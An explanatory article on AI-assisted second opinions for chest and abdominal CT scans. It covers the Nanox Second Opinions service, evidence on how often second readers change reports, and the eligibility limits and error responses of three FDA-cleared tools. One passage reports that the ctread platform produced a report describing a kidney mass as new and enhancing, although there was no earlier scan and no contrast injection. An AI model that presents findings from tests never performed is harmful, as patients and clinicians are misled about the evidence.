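# AI-supported second opinions on chest and abdominal CT scans: how radiologists review AI findings in teleradiology

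## How an AI-supported second opinion on a CT scan works

A second opinion in radiology is a new interpretation of a scan that already has a report. The patient or a doctor requests it, often through a website. The radiologist usually reads the scan remotely, which is called teleradiology. Some second-opinion services now also run artificial intelligence (AI) software on computed tomography (CT) scans of the chest and abdomen. The software measures or marks signs of chronic disease, mainly calcium in the heart's arteries, low bone density, fractured vertebrae and fat in the liver. A physician decides whether to include its results in the report. One such service is Second Opinions, a platform of USARAD, a US teleradiology company owned by the Israeli imaging company Nanox.

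These signs are seldom related to the reason for the scan. A man who has a chest CT for a stubborn cough may also have calcified coronary arteries, and the first radiologist may have left them out of the report because nobody had asked about his heart. A sign of disease found on a scan done for another reason is called an opportunistic finding. Detecting one requires no further scan. In *Look Again?*, a survey of services that sell second opinions directly to patients (Orenstein, 2024), Nanox's chief medical officer, Orit Wimpfheimer, names this as a key advantage.

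### What the scan records

A CT scanner rotates an X-ray tube around the patient and measures, from hundreds of angles, how much of the beam passes through the body. A computer uses these measurements to calculate a number for each small block of tissue, which represents how strongly that tissue weakens the beam. These numbers form a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices, from under one millimetre to about five millimetres thick.

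That number is in Hounsfield units (HU). If μ is the attenuation coefficient of a tissue, meaning the rate at which it weakens the beam per centimetre, then

HU = 1,000 × (μ of the tissue − μ of water) / (μ of water − μ of air)

Water has a value of 0 and air −1,000. Because air barely weakens the beam, a tissue that weakens it 5% more than water does has a value of about +50. Fat is near −100, a healthy liver around 60, and the dense outer layer of bone often above 1,000.

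Software can detect these diseases on a scan done for another purpose because most of them change tissue density, which the scale measures. Fat lowers the liver's value. As a rough estimate, a mixture of four parts liver tissue at 60 HU and one part fat at −100 HU averages 28 HU. Mineral loss lowers the value of the spongy bone inside a vertebra. Calcified plaque is much brighter than the blood and muscle around it. A vertebral fracture is the exception because it shows more in the bone's shape than in its density.

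Many scans use a contrast agent, usually an iodine solution that staff inject into a vein shortly beforehand. Iodine absorbs X-rays strongly, so it can raise blood from about 40 HU to several hundred. This makes vessels and tumours easier for the radiologist to see but complicates measurement. The same liver may measure 60 HU before the injection and over 100 HU a minute later, and bright blood in a coronary artery can hide the calcium in its wall. Software therefore has to suit the type of scan. Nanox's liver tool has US clearance for scans with and without contrast agent, according to Nanox's *Form 20-F*, the company's annual report for 2025 to the US securities regulator. Other tools may accept a narrower range of scans.

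### How the images travel

Hospitals store and send scans in the DICOM format (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file contains the image and a header, which lists personal and technical data such as the patient's name, the date, the slice thickness, the tube voltage and the filter that sharpened or smoothed the image. The header also contains the slope and intercept used to convert stored pixel values into Hounsfield units (HU). With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, a stored value of 1,084 becomes 60 HU.

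A radiologist might still recognise a large tumour in a photograph of the screen, but the photograph cannot be used for measurement because it lacks the scan's numerical values and the information on how the scanner produced them. The British service described in Scan.com's *Radiology Second Opinion* therefore asks for diagnostic-quality images in DICOM format, which a clinic or hospital can transfer for the patient.

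Getting the scan files used to be the main obstacle. Elliot Fishman, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins, told Orenstein that patients had to ask for a CD, which then went to the second reader by hand or courier. Electronic records and picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), the databases where hospitals keep their DICOM files, made this much easier, and companies began to offer second opinions to anyone willing to pay.

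### Triage, detection and measurement

Radiology software of this sort does three different jobs, sometimes within one product.

Triage software analyses scans as they come in and moves urgent ones, such as those showing signs of a collapsed lung, to the top of the worklist. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a false alarm makes other patients wait somewhat longer, and if the software misses an urgent scan, that scan stays roughly where it would have been anyway. Triage is of little use for a second opinion on a scan that may be weeks old.

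Detection software marks a suspected abnormality on the image, for example by drawing a box around a vertebra that may have collapsed. The radiologist can look at the marked spot and agree or disagree. If the software doesn't mark a fracture, the radiologist has to find it unaided.

Measurement software returns a number, such as the average density of the liver or a coronary artery calcium (CAC) score. A number is harder to check than a box drawn on the image, because hardly anyone can tell 45 HU from 55 HU by looking at shades of grey. To confirm the value, a radiologist has to see where the software measured, or outline a region on the image and measure again.

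Nanox's bone tool, HealthOST, marks vertebral compression fractures and assesses bone density. AuntMinnie's *Nanox gets FDA nod for HealthOST* describes this as qualitative and quantitative analysis of the spine.

An AI output is anything the software returns for a scan, such as a measurement, a category, a marked image or an error code. An AI finding is an output that indicates something abnormal. A liver density in the normal range is therefore an output but not a finding. Such an output can still be wrong, and a physician who does not correct the error gives the patient false reassurance.

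### How a second opinion differs from a first reading

The radiologist who first reads a scan often works with the site that made it, and can look up earlier scans in the same archive, call the doctor who ordered the examination, and sometimes have staff repeat a poor series of images while the patient is still there. A remote second reader has only the files and information the sender provides.

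The amount of clinical information the second reader receives depends on the service. Johns Hopkins Medicine, whose radiologists reread scans from other hospitals, asks for a diagnosis or for symptoms and signs, and for the outside report whenever possible. Second Opinions relied on a short questionnaire when it opened in 2013. First readers are not always well informed either. Sunil Kini, medical director of the rival service MDView, told Orenstein that radiologists often read scans without the background they need, and that a service in which patients question the radiologist directly can fill the gap. Kini has an interest in this argument, but it is reasonable because patients can say where it hurts. They are less likely to have their laboratory results or old scans.

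A first report can also help the second reader decide what to look at, but its mistakes can carry over into the second opinion. Scan.com promises that its radiologists examine the images from scratch, which guards against repeating those mistakes. Johns Hopkins asks for the outside report, which gives more weight to context. With either approach, the patient may end up with two signed reports that disagree.

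Most importantly for opportunistic findings, the second reader usually does not treat the patient. Fishman told Orenstein that radiologists at Johns Hopkins do many second reads, especially for cancer patients, but as part of the care that the patients' own physicians provide. A commercial platform is outside that arrangement. When Second Opinions was new, Paul Chang, a radiologist at the University of Chicago, told Yeager in *Second Opinions Online* that consultation with the patient's doctor was a good thing but would only work if the service was part of the patient's care network. This is more difficult for coronary calcium found on a lung scan, because there may be no doctor expecting a result about the heart.

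### The Second Opinions service

Michael Yuz, the radiologist who founded USARAD, launched SecondOpinions.com in May 2013 for imaging studies of any type. According to Yeager, he argued that radiologists were reading close to 100 studies a day with constant interruptions, and that every CT should have two readers. At the time he employed 50 radiologists and charged between $29 and $99.

USARAD planned to use AI software well before 2024. AuntMinnie's *USARad.com, Zebra partner to identify bone fractures* described an early partnership in which USARAD and the developer Zebra Medical Vision planned to calculate a fracture-risk score from patients' CT scans, and USARAD was to alert the patients' physicians. Nanox later announced a broader project with USARAD. According to Health Imaging's *Nanox moves to further disrupt radiology with new AI second opinion platform*, it was to start with more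 than 20 AI products and cover screening for chronic disease, triage of urgent conditions such as pneumonia, and quality checks on other radiologists' readings. Nanox then bought USARAD and Zebra within three days of each other in November 2021, and has since owned both the reading service and the software.

A narrower set of tools reached patients. On 5 June 2024 Nanox announced that Second Opinions had integrated three tools (Imaging Technology News, *Offering the power of Artificial Intelligence to their second opinion CT report*, 2024). All three had 510(k) clearance, which permits a company to market a device in the US if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges it substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. HealthCCSng detects coronary artery calcium. HealthOST assesses bone density and highlights compression fractures of the spine. HealthFLD measures liver density, which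 is low in fatty liver disease.

The announcement covers human oversight in a single sentence, which says that physicians of Second Opinions review and approve the AI results before these go into the reports of patients who submit "eligible" chest and abdominal scans. Nanox did not explain there what the physician looks at during the review, or what happens when the physician and the software disagree. On this description, a physician could approve an AI result for the signed report after taking a fresh measurement or after a quick glance. It is also unclear which physicians do the review, since the platform also offers opinions from neurologists, oncologists and orthopaedic surgeons. Here, "reviewing radiologist" means the physician who checks the AI output against the images and signs the second opinion.

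The operation behind the platform is fairly small. Nanox's annual report lists about 20 independent radiologists who actively provide teleradiology for about 100 customers with some 200 facilities. Nanox pays them a fixed fee per reading. Orenstein found that the platform's price for a CT scan had risen to $249 by 2024, plus $29 for each comparison with another study.

It is uncertain whether patients can still get the AI analysis in late 2026. The latest dated confirmation is Nanox's annual report for 2025, where the company states that consumers have direct access to the AI tools through the second opinions platform. The report dates from April 2026 or later, because it cites a market study from that month. Nanox's undated web page *Our Services* lists Second Opinions among the company's offerings.

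The company's finances give some reason for caution. Nanox (2026), in its results of 25 November, reported third-quarter revenue of $4.4 million, including $3.2 million from teleradiology. The reading business therefore continues, though the teleradiology figure does not separate second opinions from other work. In the same results, the company expressed substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern. Two weeks earlier, its board had approved a plan to cut operating expenses by 25% to 30% and reduce staff. Nanox (2026), announcing that plan, said it would advance teleradiology and explore "strategic opportunities" for its AI business, so it is unclear who will own the software in a year. Patients who want the AI analysis may want to confirm that it is included before paying.

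### The path of one scan

The steps below combine Yeager's account of the platform in 2013 with the 2024 announcement. Details of the website may have changed since.

1. Upload. The patient registers, chooses a medical specialty, fills in the questionnaire, uploads the DICOM files from a disc or drive and pays. A CT examination often contains several versions of the same images, for example thick and thin slices, and a patient may not notice that one of them is missing.

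2. Compatibility check. Someone, or some program, has to establish that the scan suits the tools: the right part of the body, an adult within the permitted ages, images of adequate quality. HealthFLD, for instance, has clearance for patients aged 18 to 75. An unsuitable scan can still go to a radiologist for an ordinary second opinion.

3. Analysis. The software locates the heart, spine or liver and returns its outputs. A result should carry the version of the software that produced it, because versions change. Nanox received clearance for a second version of HealthCCSng in August 2024, two months after the launch on the platform.

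4. Review. The reviewing radiologist interprets the whole scan, compares each AI output with the images, and approves, corrects or rejects it. Between the software and the patient, this is the only point at which a person who can read the images is certain to look at the result.

5. Signed report. The approved results join the radiologist's own observations in one document. In 2013 the platform placed it in the patient's account within a few hours and sent an e-mail with a secure link.

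6. Follow-up. The platform offered a free consultation between its radiologist and the patient's physician, or a paid one with the patient directly, and strongly recommended that patients discuss the results with their own physician. A blood test, a bone density scan or a prescription has to come from that physician. If the patient has none, or never forwards the report, an accurate finding changes nothing.

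## Deciding whether a second opinion with AI is worth having

Whether a second opinion with AI is worth paying for depends on how often the radiologist corrects the first report and how often the software adds something useful to it. Most of the evidence is about the radiologist's corrections and comes from hospitals, whose patients differ considerably from people who buy a second opinion online.

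### How often a second reader changes the report

*A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, a British study of chest imaging, cites an estimate of 3% to 5% for findings that radiologists miss in day-to-day reporting. Studies of second readings usually give higher figures. Rajpurkar, Acosta and colleagues (2024), who developed an AI tool, write in *a2z-1 for Multi-Disease Detection in Abdomen-Pelvis CT* that up to 14% of abdomen-pelvis CT reports undergo clinically important changes on second review.

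That 14% comes from Norway, where hospital radiologists often ask a colleague to check a scan before the report becomes final. In *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT*, Lauritzen and colleagues (2016) collected 1,071 consecutive scans of surgical patients that were checked this way at five public hospitals. They compared each preliminary report with the final one, and experienced gastrointestinal surgeons rated how much the changes mattered. The surgeons considered 146 changes (14%) important. Of these, 108 meant further investigations, 35 were major and implied a different treatment, and 3 were critical and required immediate action. Major or critical changes therefore occurred in about 3.5% of reports.

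*Clinical importance of reinterpretation of body CT scans obtained elsewhere* (Gollub, Panicek and colleagues, 1999), an older American study, found a similar number by a different method. It covered patients with biopsy-proved cancer who brought their scans to a specialist cancer centre. It excluded 69 scans because the two radiologists had compared them with different earlier scans, which would have produced disagreements unrelated to skill. In the remaining 143 scans, there were 24 major disagreements and 29 minor ones. Treatment changed in five cases, or 3.5%.

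More recent figures from a cancer hospital are higher. In *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations of abdominal imaging studies*, Virarkar, Jensen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 915 consecutive outside CT and MRI examinations from late 2020, only 375 of which had an outside report. The hospital's abdominal specialists disagreed with 131 of those reports. The researchers determined the correct diagnosis from clinical notes, pathology and later scans, and confirmed 88 of the discrepancies. Treatment changed for 42 patients, roughly 11% of the cases with a report.

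### Why an ordinary patient should expect less

In all these samples, a second reader was more likely than usual to find something to correct. In Norway, a radiologist had asked for the check, perhaps often because the scan was difficult or outside their usual field. At the cancer centres, every patient had a disease in which one enlarged lymph node can change the stage and therefore the treatment. When a chest CT for a cough has shown little, a second reader has far less to correct.

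Rereading every scan, instead of only the doubtful ones, yields fewer changes per scan, even among cancer patients. Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT*, followed 600 consecutive Dutch patients with invasive bladder cancer. Their scans combined CT with PET, which shows where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar, and specialists at two centres routinely reread all of them. The rereading changed the cancer stage in a clinically meaningful way for 33 patients (5.5%) and the recommended treatment for 22 (3.7%). At the larger centre, the discrepancy rate fell from 8.4% in 2015–2020 to 3.3% in 2021–2024. Lijnen and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated the benefit because many covered only specially requested reviews.

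Second Opinions charged $249 for a CT scan in 2024. If 3.7% of second opinions changed treatment, that would mean about $6,700 in fees for each change. The rate is probably lower for people without cancer, which would make the cost per change higher.

Patients may come across higher figures. *Second image interpretations change patient management*, by Yee, reports that a team led by Andrew Rosenkrantz of NYU Langone found discrepancies in 28.3% of CT second readings and changes in management almost 20% of the time across all types of imaging. Those figures include cancer and trauma imaging, so the same caution applies. Even when readings often disagree, patient care may rarely change. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* lists a study of 512 abdominal and pelvic trauma CTs in which 30% of the readings were discordant but patient care changed in only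 2.3%.

Who reads the scan each time matters more. Lauritzen and colleagues found important changes more often when the second reader was an abdominal radiologist, and less often when the first reader was one. A patient whose scan went to a generalist at a small hospital therefore has more to gain from a specialist's opinion than one whose scan a specialist has already read. If a specialist reads the scan first and a generalist reads it second, the patient could end up paying for a weaker reading that contradicts a good one. Before paying, it makes sense to ask the service which radiologist will read the scan and what field that person works in.

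Whether the radiologist works remotely seems to matter less. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* compared on-call reports with a later reference report and found clinically important differences in 98 of 1,700 teleradiology reports (5.8%) and 335 of 5,509 in-house reports (6.1%). However, those remote radiologists worked in an organised network and probably knew more about the patient than they would learn from a website questionnaire.

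Hospitals have begun to limit second readings. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2026) no longer routinely rereads out-of-state scans. For outpatients, doctors must request an exception, the scan must be less than six months old, and the patient or insurer may receive a bill.

### When the two reports disagree

A second opinion can change a report without making it more accurate. Lauritzen and colleagues measured how much the final report differed from the preliminary one, and surgeons rated the importance of the difference, but these measures don't show which report was correct. Some disagreement is just noise. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite research in which radiologists reading the same abdominal CTs disagreed with one another in up to 26% of cases and with their own earlier readings in up to 32%.

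When the two readings differed and researchers could check which was right, the second was right more often than not, though the margin varied. Lijnen and colleagues had tissue samples or clear follow-up for 25 of their 33 discrepant cases, and these supported the second reading in 20. In *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations*, Sawan, Rebeiz and colleagues (2017) studied 72 scans of patients with lymphoma and used the combined judgement of several specialties as the reference. The reports differed in 32 cases. The second opinion matched the reference in 18 of these, and in the other 14 either the first report was right or both were wrong.

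A second reader may also judge a finding less serious than the first reader did. Kim, You and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals*, studied 60 people who came to a Korean university hospital after lung cancer screening elsewhere. Lung-RADS sorts screening results into categories, each with its own recommended follow-up. The hospital's thoracic radiologists lowered the category in 26 cases and raised it in 4. Of the 43 people who received a firm diagnosis, 18 had cancer. The first readers had flagged 16 of these cancers, and the specialists flagged all 18. Of the 25 people with benign lesions, the first readers had correctly classified 5 as negative, and the specialists 17. For many of these patients, a second opinion would have meant fewer unnecessary tests.

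The comparison makes the first hospitals look less accurate than they are. Most patients came to the university hospital because a first report had flagged something, so the sample included few scans that the first hospitals had correctly cleared. Seventeen patients also had no final diagnosis. If all of them had cancer, which is an extreme assumption, the specialists would have caught 60% of all cancers and the first reports 86%.

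Second opinions may also lack independence. The second readers in the Dutch and lymphoma studies could see the first report, which may have drawn them towards its conclusions. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, some of whom avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. A radiologist at an online service has no such relationship to protect, but a paying customer may expect to hear something new.

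With two conflicting reports in hand, a patient often needs a further scan, a biopsy or simply time to find out which is correct.

### What the software can add

These studies provide little information about chronic disease because the researchers focused on changes that affected surgery or cancer care. Tagliafico, Belgioia and colleagues (2020), in *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, had bone specialists reread the scans of 70 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer that destroys bone. The specialists disagreed with the first report on something clinically important in 14 cases. However, the scoring system classed an old vertebral collapse as unimportant, although it may be the most useful finding on the scan for a patient who doesn't know that her bones are weak.

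A first report may omit such a finding because nobody asked about it, so an omission isn't always an oversight. Radiology Business also mentions large numbers of images and short reading times under heavy workloads.

Basel Yacoub and colleagues at the Medical University of South Carolina measured the gap in 2021. Ridley reports in *AI algorithm could aid radiologists in evaluating chest CT exams* that they ran AI-Rad Companion, a Siemens Healthineers product, on 100 consecutive non-contrast chest CTs and compared its results with the signed reports of the hospital's cardiothoracic radiologists. Two experienced radiologists read the scans together to provide the reference. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding whom the software or the report identified as having it. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom the software or the report identified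 as free of it.

| Finding | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, reports | Specificity, software | Specificity, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery calcium | 89.8% | 75.4% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Widened aorta | 96.3% | 25.9% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Vertebral compression fracture | 100% | 100% | 63.7% | 100% |
| Lung lesions | 92.8% | 97.6% | 82.4% | 100% |
| Emphysema | 80.6% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 97.1% |

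The reports omitted coronary calcium in about one in four patients who had it, and the software missed it in about one in ten. The difference was much larger for the aorta, but none of the three tools on the Second Opinions platform measures it. The radiologists did better on lung lesions and vertebral fractures. They made no errors on fractures, while the software raised a false alarm in more than a third of the patients without one. The overall difference on emphysema was not statistically significant.

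The fracture result is only partly reassuring. The percentages are consistent with only about nine people in the sample having a fracture, and the reports came from chest specialists at a university hospital. A busy generalist reading an abdominal scan for appendicitis might well pay less attention to the spine. The study also used a different company's software and did not test liver fat, so its results don't apply directly to the Nanox tools.

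The comparison is also limited because Yacoub's team tested the software against reports by radiologists who had not been asked to look for these five findings. The two radiologists who did look for them supplied the reference answers. A patient might therefore get much of the benefit by asking a human second reader to comment on the coronary arteries, spine and liver. The study did not test this option, which would be a fairer comparison for the software than the first report.

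Rajpurkar and colleagues offer some support from abdominal CT. They tested their tool, a2z-1, on 5,444 scans from two health systems that had not supplied its training data. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen scan with a condition above one without it was 0.958 for a blocked small bowel, 0.890 for fatty liver and 0.876 for coronary calcium. The lower scores may partly reflect the method, because the researchers took the correct answers from the radiologists' reports. If a report left out calcium that was present, detecting it counted as an error. When the researchers reviewed cases in which the tool was confident and the report disagreed, they found several real findings that the radiologist had missed. They don't report how often this happened, and as employees of the developer they had an interest in finding such omissions.

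### AI reports without a radiologist

A patient can also skip the radiologist and use ctread, a web platform that produces a written diagnostic report within seconds. *Missed Diagnosis of Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma on Noncontrast Computed Tomography* (Abenavoli, Tujjar and Alfonso, September 2026), a case report, gives an idea of the quality. It describes a 73-year-old physician with pain in his left side. A CT without contrast agent showed a small stone and a 37 mm abnormality at the top of the left kidney. The radiologist called the abnormality a cyst and recommended further investigation only "if clinically deemed necessary". His urologist treated him for the stone. Five months after the first scan, a CT with contrast agent showed a 6 cm kidney tumour, which had spread to his lungs and brain. He died within a few months.

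Afterwards, the researchers gave ctread images from the first scan. Its report flagged the kidney as highly suspicious and recommended a urology referral and a scan with contrast agent, which was good advice. But the report also contained three serious errors. It wrongly placed the mass in the middle to lower part of the kidney. It described the mass as new, although the platform had no earlier scan for comparison. It also described the mass as enhancing, meaning brighter after an injection of contrast agent, although the patient had received no injection.

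The last error is especially worrying because enhancement helps doctors tell a solid tumour from a harmless cyst, and the report presented evidence from a test that had not taken place. A radiologist comparing the text with the images should notice this quickly, but a patient is unlikely to. Narrow measurement software doesn't produce made-up comparisons with earlier scans, though it can still get a liver density wrong.

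This single case, which the researchers examined after they knew the outcome, is weak evidence that the AI would have saved the man. A senior radiologist had already picked out the most significant images from the full scan, so the software did not have to find the mass among the normal slices. Nobody tested the software on harmless cysts, and a program that labelled every cyst suspicious would have done just as well here. The senior radiologist, who also knew the outcome, found suspicious features on the same images, so the case supports a human second opinion at least as strongly. Abenavoli and colleagues conclude that AI should only supplement a radiologist, and note that ctread has had no independent clinical validation in the peer-reviewed literature.

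### Who gains least

The same patient is an example of someone with little to gain from the software on the Second Opinions platform. He had already had a heart attack and was taking aspirin, so he would have learned almost nothing from a coronary calcium result. He was asking about pain in his side, and tools for calcium, bone and liver fat don't assess a kidney mass, so only the radiologist's part of the service could have helped him.

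The same reasoning applies, with some exceptions, to people already being treated for osteoporosis or fatty liver. For example, a new vertebral fracture during osteoporosis treatment may be a reason to reconsider the drug. Someone who wants to know whether a lung nodule is cancer should choose a service for its chest radiologists and treat the AI analysis as an extra.

The software is most useful to someone who has no known heart, bone or liver disease, whose first report mentions none of these, and whose doctor is willing to act on the result. Even in a hospital, a doctor may not act on it. Imaging Technology News (2020) reports that clinicians at a Dutch university hospital did not read 537 of 4,696 second-opinion reports.

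## Checking that the scan can be analysed

Before the software analyses a scan, the service must check that the files are complete, belong to the right patient and fall within each tool's limits. Errors at this stage are hard to notice later because the reviewing radiologist sees only the images that arrived and the results the software returned.

### Upload, identity and missing images

A secure upload uses an encrypted connection and an account that other customers cannot open. The service should require the original DICOM files and avoid lossy compression, which alters pixel values. It should also compare the number of files sent with the number received, because a chest CT can consist of several hundred files and an interrupted transfer may leave some out, such as images through the middle of the heart.

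Staff then check that the images belong to the patient. They can compare the name, date of birth, sex and scan date in the header with those in the account and the first report. Many hospitals also give each examination an accession number, and if the same number appears in the header and on the report, the images and the report almost certainly belong together. Any mismatch should stop the process until someone has explained it. The cause is often harmless, such as a change of surname.

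A 45-year-old woman might use her own account to upload her 74-year-old mother's scan. If the service takes the age from the account, it will wrongly exclude the mother from the bone tool, which has a minimum age of 50. If nobody notices the mix-up, the daughter may receive a signed report about her mother's arteries. Separately, if a hospital has removed the personal details from a scan's files, the software may have no age to check.

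Staff then have to check whether every series, or stack of images, arrived. Besides thick and thin slices, there may be side views and images from before and after the injection of contrast agent. The first report can show whether a series is missing. If it describes images with and without contrast agent but only the contrast series has arrived, the calcium tool will have no suitable images to analyse, even though the hospital has them. A service that doesn't want the first report to influence its radiologist can still collect it at intake and hold it back until the new reading is finished.

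### What each tool accepts

Nanox did not say in its launch announcement what makes a chest or abdominal scan "eligible" for the AI analysis. The best guide is the summary that the manufacturer writes for each 510(k) clearance, which the FDA publishes. The table uses the summaries released in August for the current calcium tool (FDA, 2024) and in February for the liver tool (FDA, 2024). The bone tool's summary is available from Innolitics, which republishes FDA documents.

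| Tool | Age | Contrast agent | Body part | Slice thickness | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCCSng, 2021 version | 30 and over | Without | Whole heart | Up to 3.1 mm | No limit stated |
| HealthCCSng, August 2024 version | 30–85 | Without | Whole heart | Up to 5.1 mm | No limit stated |
| HealthFLD | 18–75 | With or without | A significant part of the liver | No limit stated | No limit stated |
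| HealthOST | 50 and over | With or without | At least four vertebrae | Cross-sections up to 3.1 mm, side views up to 5.1 mm | Filtered back projection only |

Both versions of the calcium tool also require a non-gated scan, meaning one not timed to the heartbeat. Routine chest CT is non-gated.

The liver summary doesn't define "a significant part". All 250 scans in Nanox's test included at least 4 cm of liver, measured from the top, so 4 cm is a sensible working minimum. Many chest scans include that much of the liver, but a service has to check that each one does.

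The spine requirement is more complicated because it depends on which vertebrae the scan shows. Doctors number the twelve vertebrae of the chest T1 to T12 and the five of the lower back L1 to L5. To check for fractures, HealthOST measures loss of height from T1 to L4, but it measures bone density only from T11 to L4. On a strict reading of the clearance, a density result needs four vertebrae from that smaller range. A chest CT that ends at L1 shows only three of them, so it could qualify for the fracture check but not the density measurement.

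Side views are the preferred input for HealthOST, and according to the summary, cross-sections can be used only as a back-up. The slice limits in the table come from *Clinical Validation of Commercial AI Software* (2025), a study of the tool on outpatient scans from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto.

These limits differ between products. Bunkerhill Health, another developer, has a calcium tool that the FDA lists for non-gated scans without contrast agent, much like Nanox's. By April 2026 it also had one for chest scans with contrast agent, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). A third company, Qure.ai, announced clearance for a tool that accepts both dedicated heart scans and routine chest CT (*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances*, 2026). One service may therefore accept a patient whom another turns away.

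### Filtered back projection

Of the restrictions in the table, patients are least likely to know about the one in the last column, which concerns how the computer turned the scanner's X-ray readings into images.

Each reading belongs to one line across the body. In simple back projection, the computer spreads each reading evenly along its line and adds up the contributions from all angles. A dense spot gets a high total because every line through it contributes, but nearby points receive some of the same contributions, so the image is blurred. Filtered back projection first applies a mathematical filter to the readings from each angle, which sharpens edges and subtracts a little on either side of each peak. When the computer adds up the filtered readings, these subtractions cancel most of the blur.

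In iterative reconstruction, the computer starts with a trial image, calculates the readings that image would have produced, compares them with the real ones, adjusts the image and repeats. This handles noisy readings better than filtered back projection does, so hospitals can use a lower radiation dose. Many newer scanners use it or a neural-network method by default. Iterative reconstruction can also change the texture and edges of the image, which may be why Nanox limited the bone tool to filtered back projection, but the summary gives no reason.

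A service that uses the bone tool only as cleared may be unable to run it on a large share of recent scans. The hospital often cannot make a new reconstruction, because that requires the raw data, which scanners commonly delete within days or weeks.

The software may not enforce the restriction itself. The Toronto researchers list the type of scan, the patient's age, the slice thickness and a tube voltage between 80 and 140 kilovolts as the things HealthOST checks in the header, but not the reconstruction method. If their list is complete, an iteratively reconstructed scan with thin slices could pass the check and return a bone density that looks like any other. A service therefore needs its own check. Many headers don't state the method plainly, so staff have to infer it from the manufacturer's code for the image filter.

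A scan that passes the automatic check may still be unsuitable. After HealthOST accepted 610 of the Toronto scans, the radiologists removed 20 of them from the study because they found cancer in the bones (16) or metal implants in the spine (4).

### Two scans, three tools

A 62-year-old woman uploads a routine chest CT taken without contrast. The slices are 5 mm thick, the scanner used iterative reconstruction, and the images cover the whole heart and the top 6 cm of the liver.

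The current calcium tool can analyse this scan because her age is within the limits, the images show the whole heart, and the 5 mm cross-sections are just under the maximum thickness. The liver tool can analyse it too. The bone tool can't, because the images were made with iterative reconstruction. If these are the only cross-sections available, they are also too thick for the bone tool, so a different reconstruction at the same thickness would not help.

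With the earlier version of the calcium tool, HealthCCSng, she would have received only a liver result, because its slice-thickness limit is 3.1 mm and her slices are 5 mm. The FDA cleared that version on 15 September 2021, and it was still the only cleared version when the AI analysis launched on Second Opinions. The hospital may also have stored a thin-slice series of the same examination, which the earlier version could have analysed if she had uploaded it.

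The newer version is stricter about age because it sets an upper limit. The 2021 version had none, and its oldest test patient was 93, according to Innolitics' *HealthCCSng*, which reproduces that version's summary. An 88-year-old whose scan has 2 mm slices would have qualified under the 2021 version but no longer does.

The second patient is a 78-year-old man with an abdominal CT. He received contrast agent, and the scanner reconstructed 2.5 mm slices by filtered back projection. The calcium tool is unsuitable because of the contrast agent and because an abdominal scan usually shows only the bottom of the heart. The liver tool can analyse scans with contrast agent, and the images show his whole liver, but he is three years over its age limit. Only the bone tool is suitable, since he is over 50 and the scan covers the spine from T11 to L4.

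A scan can be excluded even when its images are good. Nanox's clearance doesn't cover the software's measurement for this patient because of his age, but the images may show his liver clearly, and the radiologist can still look at it and comment.

### Results, refusals and errors

The calcium tool's summary describes four possible responses to a scan. A service should treat each of them differently.

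| Response | What happened | What to record | What to tell the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | The scan is outside the input limits, so no analysis took place | The limit it failed | The software did not assess the arteries, and why |
| Success | The tool returned a score and a category: zero, low, medium or high | Score, category and the series used | The result, if the radiologist approves it |
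| Success without a category | The tool found signs of metal that suggest known heart disease | The missing category and what the radiologist sees there | No calcium category is available, and why |
| Failure | The analysis began, but an error stopped it | The error code and any second attempt | The software could not complete the assessment |

In the third response, the tool withholds a category but still counts the analysis as a success. This can happen, for example, when the patient has a coronary stent, a metal tube that holds a narrowed artery open and can be as bright as calcium on CT. A program that checks only for the word "success" could group this patient with those who have a usable result, although a stent means that the patient already has coronary disease. The response also contradicts the summary, according to which the tool gives a category and a score "in all cases of success".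 A service should therefore test what its own installation returns for such a scan.

The summaries for the liver and bone tools mention error codes for scans that fail the input check or the analysis, but don't include a comparable list of responses. The service has to get that information from Nanox.

The main danger is that someone mistakes a missing result for a normal one. The calcium tool can give other clinicians a list of the scans it analysed successfully, but a patient whose scan it rejected does not appear on that list. The bone tool highlights vertebrae that have lost more than a set amount of height, so a spine without highlights may be healthy or may not have been analysed. If a program stores a missing calcium score in a database as 0, the rejected scan appears to have the most reassuring result the tool can give.

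Few scans failed in the manufacturer's tests. The calcium tool returned a result for 427 of 436 scans, and the liver tool did so for all 250. USARAD, the company behind Second Opinions, supplied some of the scans for the calcium test, which makes that test more relevant here than most. But Nanox assembled these collections for testing, and patients' own uploads are likely to be messier.

HealthOST did not analyse 65 of the 675 scans in Toronto, almost 10%, even though the researchers had chosen only patients old enough for it. In 34 cases the software detected less than 15 cm of spine, and in 13 it detected fewer than four vertebrae. Eight scans had fewer than 20 images, seven had no valid series, and the other three failed because of a system error. With a more complete upload, the software might have been able to analyse some of the scans that had too few images or no valid series.

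For most products, the reasons why some scans can't be analysed are unknown. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid opportunistic detection of vertebral fragility fractures* (2025), guidance for England's health service that covers HealthOST, counts a scan as a failure if the software can't process it or can't produce a definitive report. Eleven of the studies behind the guidance gave failure rates, but most did not report the causes. NICE has asked the companies to collect data on both the rates and the causes.

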